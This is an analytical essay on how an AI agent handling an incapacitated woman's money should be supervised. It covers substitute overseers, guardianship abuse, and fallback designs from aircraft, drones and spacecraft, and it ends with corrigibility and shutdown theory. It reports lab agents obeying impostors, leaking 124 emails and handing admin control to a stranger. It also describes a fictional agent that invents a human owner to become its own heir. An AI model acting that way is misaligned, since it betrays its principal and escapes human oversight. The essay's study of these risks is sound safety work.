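Max Brod used his own judgement when he published the manuscripts Kafka had asked him to burn, and people still argue about whether he was right. An agent that follows instructions literally is easier to check, because a bank or a relative can compare what it did with what the principal wrote. But writing rules that cover every case is practically impossible. Fagerlin and Schneider point out that even legislators can't do it, which is why courts have to interpret statutes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found the same gaps in contracts.

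People may also mean less than their words suggest. *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* describes a fit older woman who said, "I would never want to be on machines." When the interviewer asked whether she would accept machines temporarily if she could return to normal, she was no longer certain. Without that question, someone following her statement literally could have let her die of a treatable illness.

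Discretion handles such cases better if the agent's judgement is good. *Development of a Dementia-Focused End-of-Life Planning Tool* notes that some people with dementia deliberately give only spoken wishes because they don't want to limit the discretion of the person who will decide for them. But that person can talk to doctors, and relatives can challenge their decisions. If an AI agent has the same discretion while Margaret is unconscious, someone needs to check how it is used, and the lack of supervision was the original problem.

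One workable compromise is for the agent to use the principal's values to choose among the actions that the rules permit. Knowing that Margaret wants to live near her friends, the agent could then register her for temporary housing, which costs nothing and is easy to cancel. But it could not sign a lease to fulfil that wish, because she never gave it permission to sign one.

Margaret could also attach a reason to each rule, such as "pay the rent so that I keep my home". When the city closes the building, the agent can see that the reason may no longer apply. It should keep paying and ask a person to look into it, because the notice might be forged or the closure might last only a week. Asking helps only if Margaret has named someone to ask.

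### Review dates and rehearsal

Old instructions are less reliable, but nobody has measured how quickly instructions to AI agents go out of date. The medical figures allow a rough estimate. If 29 percent of preferences change over two years, at a steady rate, about 16 percent would differ after one year and 58 percent after five. These figures are probably too high for Margaret's rent and too low for her feelings about a new grandchild. They also ignore people who change their minds and later change back, as many hospital patients do. Reviewing instructions every year would still be much safer than leaving them unchecked for five.

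If Margaret misses a review, her instructions should not all lapse. Permission to make new investments can reasonably end on the review date, but a ban on paying strangers should stay in force, because lifting it would give the agent more freedom just when she might be ill.

Rehearsal can expose bad instructions while Margaret can still fix them. In the *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, participants watch a simulation of their agent dealing with a grieving relative, an impostor or an unexpected request, and then rewrite the clauses that fail. The interviewer also looks for contradictions, such as forbidding the agent to spend money while giving it duties that cost money. Margaret could switch off her agent's bank connection and test it with an invented letter from a nephew and an invented lease. She should write down her own answer before she sees the agent's, as participants did in the ACPAgent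 study, so that its reasoning doesn't influence her.

A successful rehearsal gives only limited reassurance. If the agent matched her decisions in all 20 randomly chosen test cases, its true error rate on such cases could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent, since an agent with that rate would get all 20 right about one time in 20. She can also test it only on events she has thought of, and she would probably not have thought of a crack in the wall. She should repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, because the new one may interpret the same page differently. One ACPAgent participant said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the system.

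## People who take over supervision

When the city closes Margaret's building in the fourth week, her agent needs someone to ask. This substitute overseer would be entitled to supervise the agent in her place. A relative, a lawyer, a court, a company or another piece of software could each do part of the job.

### Six candidates

| Candidate | Who appoints it | What it can see | Powers it gains | Who checks it |
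|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named successor, listed in the vendor's app | Margaret | What she chose to share, such as alerts and the agent's log | Noticing, revoking and overriding, as far as the vendor's app allows | Nobody, unless she names a second person |
| Human attorney | Margaret, in a formal document | The accounts and papers the document covers; the agent's log if the vendor cooperates | All three, within the document's limits | A court or public guardian, usually after a complaint |
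| Court-appointed guardian | A court | The affairs the court order covers | All three, within the order | The court or a public guardian, through regular reports |
| Panel whose members must agree | Margaret | Whatever each member receives | All three, but slowly | The members check each other |
| Service provider | Nobody; its control comes from running the agent | The agent's actions, but little of Margaret's life | Revoking and overriding; noticing only if its staff or software look | Its managers, regulators and courts |
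| Automated monitor | Margaret or the vendor | Payments and messages as they happen | Noticing, and blocking single actions if the bank or vendor allows it | Whoever receives its alerts |

A named successor can press the agent's stop button, but Margaret's bank has no duty to follow their instructions. An attorney can deal with the bank but may have no login for the agent. If the attorney borrows Margaret's password, the log will show the attorney's orders as Margaret's. It would be simplest for Margaret to give one person, such as her sister, both power of attorney and a separate login.

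A court can appoint a guardian for someone who made no plans, but the appointment would probably come too late to help in a six-week illness. In England and Wales, the guardian of a person who lacks capacity is called a deputy. The High Court can also appoint a guardian for someone who is missing, without any finding about their mental capacity. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records only seven such guardianships under supervision, compared with more than 64,000 deputyships.

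The service provider can act at once, but its reasons may have nothing to do with Margaret. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory tests of working AI agents. One agent's answers on politically sensitive subjects kept breaking off with an "unknown error", which the paper attributes to the company that supplied the agent's model. A provider that can interrupt an agent without explanation should at least have to tell a substitute overseer when it does so.

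An automated monitor can watch all night, but it can't find out whether Margaret has a nephew. It also shouldn't be a second language model that just agrees with the first. Medda and Gong note that several agents can agree on an action that none of them has authority to take. In their design, a model proposes each step and separate, fixed rules determine whether it is permitted, so the model cannot grant itself permission. A monitor of this kind works well for alerting Margaret's sister but would be a poor replacement for her.

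### Stopping and redirecting

A woman interviewed for *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) described her 92-year-old mother-in-law, who had knocked off about four wing mirrors and would not give up driving. Her children had not stopped her, but a mechanic finally did by telling her he couldn't pass her car at its inspection.

The mechanic could keep the car off the road, but he gained no right to drive it. Similarly, permission to stop an agent lets the overseer block an action or suspend the agent's authority. Permission to redirect an agent lets the overseer give it new orders, such as paying someone, selling shares or signing a lease. A dishonest person who can only stop Margaret's agent might cost her some late fees or an insurance policy, but one who can redirect it can take her savings. Stopping should therefore be much easier than redirecting.

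Suppose Margaret names her sister, her neighbour and a friend. Each answers the phone on a given day with probability 0.7, and each has a 2 percent chance of being dishonest, all independently. If any one of them can stop the agent, the chance that somebody is available to do so is

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97 percent.

If redirecting it takes two of the three, the chance that enough of them are available is

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ ≈ 78 percent.

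The chance that at least one of the three is dishonest is about 6 percent, but the chance that two are is only about 0.12 percent. That protection justifies waiting a day or two for a second approval when the order is to sell shares. Requiring two approvals would be a bad rule for stopping the agent, because on about one day in five nobody could halt it if it were emptying the account. These figures are invented and assume the three are independent, but two siblings may go on holiday together or share a grudge. A panel of people who hardly know each other would be safer, though slower to agree.

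The main objection is that making an agent easy to stop invites obstruction. A relative who dislikes Margaret's choices could freeze her agent until everyone else gave in. In one case Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher with a real complaint about privacy pressed an agent for larger and larger concessions. The agent eventually agreed to leave its chat server and stopped responding to other people. Its owner reversed this with a single message, but Margaret could not have sent one from hospital.

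This is a good reason to limit what a stop does and how long it lasts. A stop by one person could suspend new payees, contracts and any share sales not needed to pay the bills, while the rent continues under its own cap. The stop could lapse after three days unless a second overseer confirms it, and nobody could make more than one unconfirmed stop a month. Even if all three of Margaret's overseers misused the power in turn, they would suspend the agent's discretionary work for nine days a month. Halting the rent should require two people, unless there is clear evidence that someone has stolen the agent's credentials.

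The instruction to stop should also go to the bank and the vendor, which can enforce it. A message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent cooperates, and an agent that obeys such messages from anyone is easy to obstruct.

### How often human substitutes fail

Courts often appoint a guardian to protect someone from abuse, but some guardians then abuse that person themselves, as the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment* points out. About 1.3 million American adults are under guardianship or a similar order, and other people control at least $50 billion of their assets, according to Howze (2026), in *Judicial Leadership*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that the national extent of elder abuse by guardians was unknown, because states lacked reliable figures even for the number of guardians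 (GAO, 2016). Officials and organisations told it that financial exploitation appeared to be among the most common types of abuse.

FEDweek reports that an earlier GAO review, from 2010, found that guardians in 20 cases had stolen or otherwise improperly obtained $5.4 million, an average of $270,000 a case. These cases show how much one person with full control can take, but not how common theft is.

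England and Wales have better records. In the year to March 2026, the Office of the Public Guardian had about 10.6 million powers of attorney on its register and received 13,183 concerns about attorneys, deputies and others. It accepted 28 percent of these for investigation and referred the rest elsewhere. It closed 2,982 investigations that year, of which about 390 (13 percent) led to court action. Another 5 percent ended in a milder remedy, such as asking the attorneys for revised accounts a few months later. The remaining 82 percent needed no further action because the investigation had either resolved the problem or found no evidence of one.

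The true rate of abuse among attorneys who are in charge must be higher than the tiny share of the register that 390 represents, though the figures don't show by how much. Many of the registered powers were granted by people who are still well and manage their own money, and a person with dementia may never notice a theft or know where to report it.

Two of the agency's case examples resemble the two errors an AI agent can make. In one, attorneys made large gifts from the money of the person they were supposed to protect, left that person in debt and neglected the person's care, which led to serious injuries. The attorneys refused to produce accounts, so investigators got the records from the banks. The Court of Protection cancelled the powers of attorney and appointed a professional deputy. In the other, a care home served an eviction notice over unpaid fees. The attorneys had stolen nothing,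 but they felt overwhelmed and had not decided whether to sell the person's house. With some help they arranged to defer the payment, and the home withdrew the notice.

Remedies can be slow. The agency assessed 97 percent of possible safeguarding risks within two working days, but its investigations took an average of 198 working days, or about nine months, against a target of 70. Margaret would have been home long before an investigation ended, even one that met the target. In the United States, a court can remove a guardian, but like an investigation, this usually comes after the damage is done. The court can also demand a new bond, a financial guarantee that can compensate the person if the guardian misuses their money.

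Some courts don't receive the information they need to catch abuse. In Texas, the Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* covers reviews of 7,590 guardianship files. About 34 percent of the active cases did not comply with the reporting rules, and 40 percent lacked the required annual accounts. The reviewers also found that 474 of the people under guardianship had died. Most of the files came from the 22 counties with the worst results in earlier reviews, so these problems are probably less common across the state as a whole. A missing account doesn't prove theft, but it makes theft harder for a judge to detect.

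An AI agent could make this part of supervision easier, because its log records every payment and who ordered it. Margaret could have a monthly statement sent to both her sister and her neighbour. The bank or vendor should produce the statement, so that her sister cannot order the agent to leave something out.

A public guardian may not be able to supervise everyone she names. According to the Office of the Public Guardian's *What to do if OPG can't investigate your concerns*, the agency can investigate only people appointed through a power of attorney, a deputyship or a guardianship. If her neighbour's only authority comes from a button in an app, a complaint about the neighbour would have to go to social services or the police. The agency also seems unable to investigate a complaint about the AI agent itself, unless an attorney was responsible for how it was used.

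### What older adults and caregivers want

Chang and colleagues asked 34 people about AI agents that could help someone whose memory was failing. Sixteen were older adults who considered themselves healthy. The others were nine pairs, each an older adult with memory problems and the relative who cared for them. The researchers showed participants illustrated stories and asked what the agent should have done. In one story, an agent tells a woman that she has been giving her niece an unusual amount of money.

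The healthy participants wanted to control the agent and have it stay in the background. Many resisted the idea of using one yet, though they expected it to know them well if they ever needed it. People with memory problems were more willing to let it take an active part in decisions, and wanted it to speak up for them as they became less able to speak for themselves. One woman suggested including the agent in her legal papers. Caregivers felt responsible for what happened and generally wanted the final say; a 20-year-old caring for a parent said, "I would like to make my own choice."

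Older adults and caregivers also disagreed about what to keep private. Some older adults feared that an agent would tell their children about their driving. Caregivers wanted to decide which relatives and friends heard about the person's decline, partly to protect that person's dignity.

Some participants wanted an agent as an advocate because they distrusted the human alternatives. One described a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without asking her. The friend was afraid that she would lose her son's love if she objected. Most participants thought relatives would find it harder to accuse an agent of selfish motives. They may be right, but the company behind the agent can have its own motives, such as earning a commission on what the agent buys.

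The study leaves open what an agent should do when the older person wants it to take charge on her behalf but the caregiver wants to control it. It seems best for Margaret to decide this while she is well. She could let her sister redirect the agent, but require the bank to hold any order that conflicts with Margaret's written instructions and to notify her neighbour. Her sister would still make most decisions, and the agent could explain what Margaret had asked for without having a veto.

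The participants were reacting to stories, and might feel differently after living with a real agent for a year. Most came from senior centres in poorer areas of one American city, so the results may not apply elsewhere. The disagreement over control still matters, because a vendor that asks only healthy customers what they want will design for people who expect to stay in charge.

### Proving who is in charge

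An agent that can take orders from a substitute supervisor can be deceived by a thief posing as one. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had their own email, chat accounts and file storage. Some researchers behaved like ordinary users and others tried to make the agents fail. The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look openly harmful. One agent disclosed 124 emails after a stranger called a request urgent. Agents rejected some impostors but accepted another as the owner and gave that person administrative control.

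Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. The software was at an early stage, and its models are no longer current. But none of the owners was incapacitated, and they could usually step in and repair the damage when an agent went wrong. Margaret could not step in, so her agent might obey the wrong person for six weeks.

The agent should therefore not decide who its new overseer is. Margaret could register her sister with the vendor while she is well, and the vendor could give her sister a login that stays inactive until it has evidence that Margaret is incapacitated. The vendor then has to check both the sister's identity and whether the sister's authority has begun. Both checks are needed because the supposed nephew could really be Margaret's nephew and still have no right to give orders.

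Public registers can help an AI vendor check a power of attorney. In England and Wales, an attorney can generate a secure code that lets a bank view the registered document online. A vendor could use the same service to check that the document exists and whom it names, but would still have to confirm that the person presenting the code is that attorney.

Hu and Fangting use a fictional technical standard, ERC-42424, to explore how far such checks can go. The standard, dated 2035, covers AI agents on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, and requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir does, registered humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

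The scheme depends on proof that the owner has died, which gives people a reason to fake or conceal a death. Someone could have a living owner declared dead and take over their agents, or hide a death and keep the proceeds. An heir to a valuable agent might also have a reason to want the owner dead. In the fiction, the designers respond by requiring several independent witnesses, delaying the transfer and letting the owner cancel it by proving they are alive, but each fix brings back the sort of institution that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

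Proof of humanity, the other weak point, is meant to stop an agent from naming itself as heir, but the fictional agent described earlier gets past it by inventing a human owner. Stronger identity checks make a false identity more valuable, so attackers try harder to obtain one. Hu and Fangting conclude that this contest has no stable end, and that an agent able to pass as a person could become its own heir.

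The standard is fictional, so it is not evidence that any of this will happen. But the owner's chance to cancel the transfer, like the challenge period described earlier, would not protect Margaret while she is in a coma, so at least one witness has to be a person or institution that would know she is alive, such as a hospital.

Hu and Fangting also describe an Ethereum proposal, ERC-7878, which lets the owner of digital tokens record a will and name executors. After announcing the death, the executors must observe a waiting period before they can transfer the tokens. Unlike tokens, an agent would go on trading and signing contracts during that period, so an heir or substitute should be able to stop it as soon as the period begins, but redirect it only when the period ends.

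### Handing control back

How easily Margaret can regain control depends on who took over. In England and Wales, a person who has regained capacity can cancel a lasting power of attorney, or remove one attorney if at least one other remains. Ending a deputyship requires an order from the Court of Protection, even though the deputyship should last only while the person lacks capacity.

Few people leave guardianship in the American states where this has been studied. Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, found that about 30 adults had their rights restored between October 2018 and March 2021, out of roughly 12,000 under guardianship. That is about one in a thousand each year. Many of the others may have had permanent conditions, but Virginia did not then require courts to review guardianships periodically, and JLARC thought this might have kept some people under guardianship unnecessarily.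 The Administration for Community Living, a US federal agency, cites a study that found only 275 terminations of guardianship in four states over three years.

People under guardianship may not regain their rights even where the law makes it easy to ask. According to FindLaw, Virginia lets the person, the guardian or anybody else ask a court to restore those rights, and someone without a lawyer can start the process informally. But the person may not know that they can ask, and a paid guardian has little reason to suggest it.

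It would be better for a substitute's authority over an AI agent to expire. Margaret's sister could lose her power to redirect the agent after 90 days unless an independent assessor found that Margaret still could not make the decisions in question. If nobody arranged an assessment, the agent would go back to paying only routine bills, which would give her sister a reason to arrange one. Full control should not return to Margaret automatically, because she might still be impaired.

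When Margaret is ready to resume control, the vendor should cancel her sister's power to redirect the agent, along with any credentials her sister created for other people or sub-agents. Margaret should get a list of everything that changed while she was away, including new payees, standing payments, contracts and instructions. Her own instructions should take effect again unless she chooses to keep her sister's. Otherwise the agent might keep following orders from someone who no longer has authority over it.

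Her sister could keep the power to stop the agent for a few more months, in case Margaret's recovery is less complete than it looked. Margaret could end that arrangement too, by giving her neighbour a week's notice.

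## How aircraft, vehicles and spacecraft behave when their operator is lost

Until Margaret's sister or someone else takes over, her agent does whatever its designers set as the default. Engineers have long designed such defaults for other machines, because train drivers and pilots sometimes collapse at the controls and spacecraft sometimes lose contact with Earth. These defaults have saved some machines and wrecked others.

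### Trains and cars

A train is the easiest case because it can usually just stop. US federal rules require many locomotives to have an alerter, which sounds an alarm when the driver hasn't touched the controls for a while and applies the brakes if nobody responds. The driver can reset it by pressing a button or moving a control. The interval before the alarm varies with speed so that the train always covers about two-thirds of a mile, which takes 40 seconds at 60 miles an hour and 80 seconds at 30.

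An AI agent's check-ins could work the same way. A check-in could be due each time the agent has spent a certain amount or made a certain number of decisions. Check-ins would then be more frequent in busy weeks, when more can go wrong.

On some older trains, the only safeguard against an incapacitated driver is a pedal or handle that the driver must hold in position. In January 2003 a driver near Waterfall, in New South Wales, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The train derailed at about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit, killing him and six passengers. An alerter that required a new action from the driver would probably have stopped the train. An AI agent's check-in would have the same flaw if Margaret's phone could satisfy it by staying logged in.

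Cars can stop too, but where they stop matters more. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. The car monitors the driver for signs of alertness, such as blinking or movement. If it detects too few, it gives a warning, and within 15 seconds it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" at least ten seconds after that prompt, slowing to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The driver can take over at any point, but after a full stop must restart the car before using the automation again.

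A stationary car on a motorway is still in danger, so some automated cars try to pull over. Pulling over can be worse than staying put. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began a routine move to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision.

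Stopping to ask for help can also fail when many machines do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis crossed thousands of junctions with dead traffic lights, but some stopped to ask remote staff for confirmation. Waymo said a spike in these requests caused delays and added to the congestion. An AI vendor could face a similar spike if an earthquake left thousands of customers unable to answer their agents on the same day.

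### Emergency landings

An aircraft can't stop until it has landed. In 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew, then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. The Air Current, an aviation news service, says this accident inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which can land a small aircraft without a pilot.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways Autoland can start. A pilot or passenger can press a button. The system can also detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and take over if the pilot doesn't respond. After a loss of cabin pressure, the aircraft first descends automatically, and Autoland takes over if there is still no response. If a pilot simply stops touching the controls, the displays eventually show the question "Are you alert?", which the pilot can answer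 by touching a button, according to AOPA's *Hands Off*.

According to the British Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), Autoland waits two minutes after automatic activation, or up to ten seconds after someone presses the button. It then sends an emergency code, broadcasts a mayday call and normally flies straight for 25 seconds to give controllers time to clear other traffic. It chooses an airport, lands and brakes to a stop on the runway.

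The system relies heavily on other people to keep its path clear, because it cannot detect other aircraft or follow a controller's instructions. It will land even if something is blocking the runway. If it loses its satellite signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns.

Garmin Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. Autoland landed it near Denver. The system's radio broadcasts announced "pilot incapacitation", but neither pilot was incapacitated. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) includes a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, that the incorrect reports came solely from these automated messages. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and chosen to leave the system engaged because of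 icing, cloud, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure. The FAA's first statement, which AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reproduces, mentioned lost radio contact but not incapacity.

Garmin confirmed that this was the first start-to-finish use of Autoland in an actual emergency (King Air Magazine, *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*). It was still the only recorded real-world activation by October 2026, when more than 2,500 aircraft had the system (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). Autoland therefore has no recorded landing with a pilot who was actually incapacitated, though such emergencies do occur. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) describes a passenger who safely landed another model of King Air after the pilot's fatal cardiac arrest.

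The distinction matters because Garmin designed Autoland for an aircraft that would otherwise probably crash. Regulators accepted lower reliability than they require of airliners' automatic landing systems, which made Autoland affordable for small aircraft. Suppose, with made-up figures, that Autoland lands safely 99 percent of the time, a capable crew 99.99 percent, and an aircraft with an unconscious crew and no Autoland almost never. Autoland would then save nearly every unconscious crew but multiply a capable crew's risk by a hundred. The King Air's crew may still have been right to use it, since conditions were much worse than usual.

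Those pilots also found Autoland inconvenient to supervise, because they could talk only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled it altogether. An AI agent with an all-or-nothing fallback like this could not return Margaret's powers to her one at a time.

A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button, and the system does not check whether the pilot is fit to fly. A confused pilot could therefore cancel it, but a capable pilot has to be able to take over at once when the ground is approaching. Margaret's agent usually has days to spare, so its vendor has time to check her judgement before handing back control of her savings.

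### Drones that lose their radio link

A drone's pilot may be perfectly well but unable to send it commands, much like an owner who has lost a key. The FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016) explains that some drones then broadcast the code 7400 and fly a pre-programmed route. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA paper on large cargo drones, describe the process in stages:

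1. The signal weakens. A proposal to the UN's aviation agency would wait 30 seconds near an airport, and four minutes elsewhere, before treating the link as lost.
2. The drone broadcasts its code and generally keeps to its current route for a set time, so that controllers can move other traffic.
3. It follows its stored instructions, which may be to carry on, circle or divert to another airport.
4. If the link returns, the pilot and controllers agree how the drone will rejoin normal traffic. The emergency ends only when it has done so.

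The last stage resembles Margaret's return, when logging in is only the first step towards taking back control.

Sakakeeny and colleagues want the procedure to be predictable to controllers, flexible enough for many situations, and able to land the drone safely even if the weather changes. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that American rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight were still under federal review in early December 2026.

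Military and border-patrol drones have used lost-link procedures for years, and several crashes show how the procedures can fail. In September 2023 the crew of a $26.1 million American MQ-9 misjudged an electrical fault and set the aircraft to circle over the sea. Investigators concluded that an emergency route home would have saved it, but the crew never gave it one. When the link failed, the aircraft kept circling for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*.

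The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) found that a failing computer had probably corrupted a Predator drone's stored emergency route in January 2016. The aircraft lost its link, headed for the wrong location and altitude, and descended into the ground.

In April 2006, a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, could not carry out its lost-contact fallback because its engine had no power. The US National Transportation Safety Board determined that the pilot had skipped a checklist while moving control from one console to another and accidentally cut off the fuel. He then shut down the ground transmitter, which should have made the aircraft climb and fly a set course until contact returned. Instead, it sank out of radio range (AeroSafety World, 2007).

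Similar things could happen to Margaret's agent. It might have no instruction for what to do if the city closes her building, or it might lose part of her page when the vendor updates its software. It might know which bills to pay but have no money left in the current account. Accident reports leave out the flights that ended well, so these cases don't show how often lost-link procedures fail.

### Spacecraft that lose contact with Earth

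A distant spacecraft has nowhere to land, and nobody can reach it to make repairs. It has to keep its batteries charged and its equipment warm while it tries to restore contact. Many spacecraft have a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft tries alternatives, such as a backup receiver, in case its own equipment is at fault.

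In April 1978 NASA's controllers, busy with a problem on Voyager 1, neglected to send Voyager 2 a command for a week. When its timer ran out, Voyager 2 switched to its backup receiver, although the main one still worked. The backup turned out to be faulty. The spacecraft later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. After another week without commands, it tried the backup again, and this time engineers found a way to get commands through despite the fault. If Voyager 2 had tried each receiver only once, it would have been lost.

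In October 2014, NASA lost contact with STEREO-B, a spacecraft that studied the Sun, while testing a timer that restarted its systems after 72 hours without a command. Controllers ran the test because the spacecraft would soon pass behind the Sun and be out of contact for months. After the restart, they received a weak signal and then nothing. They regained contact for a few weeks in 2016, after 22 months, but never recovered the spacecraft.

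Restarting an AI agent could cause a similar loss on a smaller scale. If the restart logged the agent out of the bank, and the bank sent a new login code to Margaret's phone, the agent could no longer pay her rent. Its designers should test a restart without access to the principal's phone, using an account where a failure does no harm.

### Sorting Margaret's tasks

The safe fallback depends on what the machine is doing. It can require a good deal of further action, as when an aircraft looks for a runway or a spacecraft tries its other receiver. Margaret's agent is doing several kinds of work at once, so a single command to stop or carry on would be wrong for some of that work.

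| Task | Fallback behaviour | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to new people, new contracts, new investments | Stop | A real nephew has to wait, or the landlord withdraws his offer |
| A half-finished change of insurer | Finish it, or restore the old policy | The new insurer asks something only Margaret can answer |
| A share sale that has gone through but not yet paid out | Move the money to the current account, then stop | The price was poor, and nobody can reverse the sale |
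| Rent, utilities and insurance premiums | Continue within the caps | The current account runs out |
| Selling enough shares to cover those bills | Continue within the caps | A long illness uses up the portfolio |
| Keeping a log and trying to reach her contacts | Continue | A contact has changed their number |

The column a task belongs in can change while Margaret is in hospital. The lease, for example, can safely wait only until the landlord's deadline is near. The insurer's question about an empty flat can be urgent even though it looks like ordinary mail, because some policies reduce their cover after thirty days. Each task that stops therefore needs a date when further delay becomes harmful. Before that date, the agent should pass the matter to someone entitled to decide, or at least ask the landlord or insurer for more time.

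The rent depends on the share sales, so freezing every sale as a precaution would cut off the rent money, much as the Predator B's pilot cut off the aircraft's fuel.

### Limits of the comparison

The designers of these machines usually knew what a good outcome would be. A train stopped on the track or an aircraft stopped on a runway is normally safer than a moving one with nobody in control. Margaret's affairs have no comparable safe state, because her rent falls due and her insurance can lapse even if the agent does nothing.

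Engineers can also test a narrow task repeatedly. Garmin began flight tests for Autoland in 2014, made its first fully automated landing in early 2016 and won certification in 2020. Runways vary far less than the messages an AI agent might have to handle, such as letters from landlords. An AI vendor can test whether its software blocks payments to strangers, but it can't test how the software would respond to every family dispute that might arrive by email. This is another reason to use ordinary code for the fixed parts of the fallback, such as spending caps.

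The machines also operate among people trained to help. When an aircraft broadcasts an emergency code, controllers know what it means and move other traffic. Margaret's bank has no similar way to learn that her agent is running without her. A standard signal would be useful, but it should go only to her bank, her vendor and the contacts she chose, because a thief could exploit it. The supposed nephew might also study the agent's fallback and look for a way to profit from it, a risk that bad weather doesn't pose to an aircraft.

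Margaret's agent also has to work without her for much longer than Autoland or an alerter has to work without an operator. Autoland announced its landing in Colorado 19 minutes ahead, and an alerter acts in seconds. Margaret's agent has to manage for six weeks, during which her building closes and her instructions go out of date. Voyager 2 has lasted far longer, but engineers have spent decades sending it new commands.

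## Whether an AI agent should stop, wait or carry on

The designers of Margaret's agent can write fixed fallbacks for the rent and the share sales, but not for every letter that might arrive over six weeks. Where there is no fallback, the outcome depends on what the agent is inclined to do when its principal stops answering. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have mostly worked on the related problem of building a "corrigible" agent, which lets people correct it and switch it off.

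Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements:

- The agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

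All four concern the agent's dealings with somebody else. While Margaret is unconscious, nobody tries to alter her agent or turn it off, so the agent can meet the first requirement for six weeks and still sign a bad lease.

The third requirement, that an agent should tend to repair safety measures, would help Margaret more. Her evening checks are a safety measure, and they have stopped. An agent that met this requirement would text her neighbour and make sure her sister could see its log. But most of the theory below leaves out repair and is mainly about whether an agent accepts shutdown when someone asks for it.

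### Harms's two answers

Max Harms, who runs a fund for corrigibility research, once proposed what a corrigible agent should do if it watched its principal die. *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (Harms, 2026) quotes the proposal, which works roughly as follows.

1. The agent quickly tries to write a note explaining that it has no principal, in case it is mistaken about the death.
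2. If it was carrying out an order, it finishes that order in the ordinary way.
3. It shuts down. If the principal told it to destroy itself, it does that instead, and if the principal named a successor, it defers to the successor.

The agent would do the same if the principal had been missing for a long time without explanation.

This suits an agent on a single errand, such as booking a flight, but Margaret's order to pay the usual bills has no last step. If the agent treats it as an order in progress, it never shuts down. If it finishes only today's payment, next month's rent goes unpaid. The agent also has to decide how long a silence should last before it shuts down. On the earlier figures, an agent that shut down after five silent days would be wrong about 99 times in 100. Naming her sister as successor would solve much of this.

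On 22 November 2026, Harms revised the proposal. The agent should now become passive, meaning it stops acting on the outside world but stays aware of it and able to think. This is mainly because the agent may be mistaken, and a mistake is easier to correct if the agent can still listen. If Margaret had a lucid hour in the second week and borrowed a nurse's phone, a passive agent could take her call. If the agent had shut down instead, somebody would have to know that it existed and how to restart it.

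Harms describes a debate with someone who still favours shutdown. They were discussing an agent that is switched on for the first time and believes its makers left an important part of corrigibility undefined. Harms considers this analogous to the principal's death, because in both cases the agent has no clear way to proceed.

There is a good case for shutdown. The supposed nephew can't trick a program that isn't running, and such a program can't reason its way into making an exception. Margaret's sister can easily confirm that the agent is off, but it would be much harder for her to confirm that a running agent with live credentials is doing nothing. A passive agent also has to decide whose messages to act on. If a message from Margaret's sister can wake it, the nephew will pose as her sister.

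The revised answer still seems better for Margaret, provided that the bank and vendor suspend the agent's credentials and restore them only through a login registered in advance. The agent could then listen without being able to spend. Neither answer provides a way to pay the rent, but paying a fixed sum to a known account doesn't need a language model, so the bank could keep making those payments, within their caps, while the agent is passive.

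### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would choose to let someone stop it. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose an action has an 80 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

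0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the robot waits, a rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

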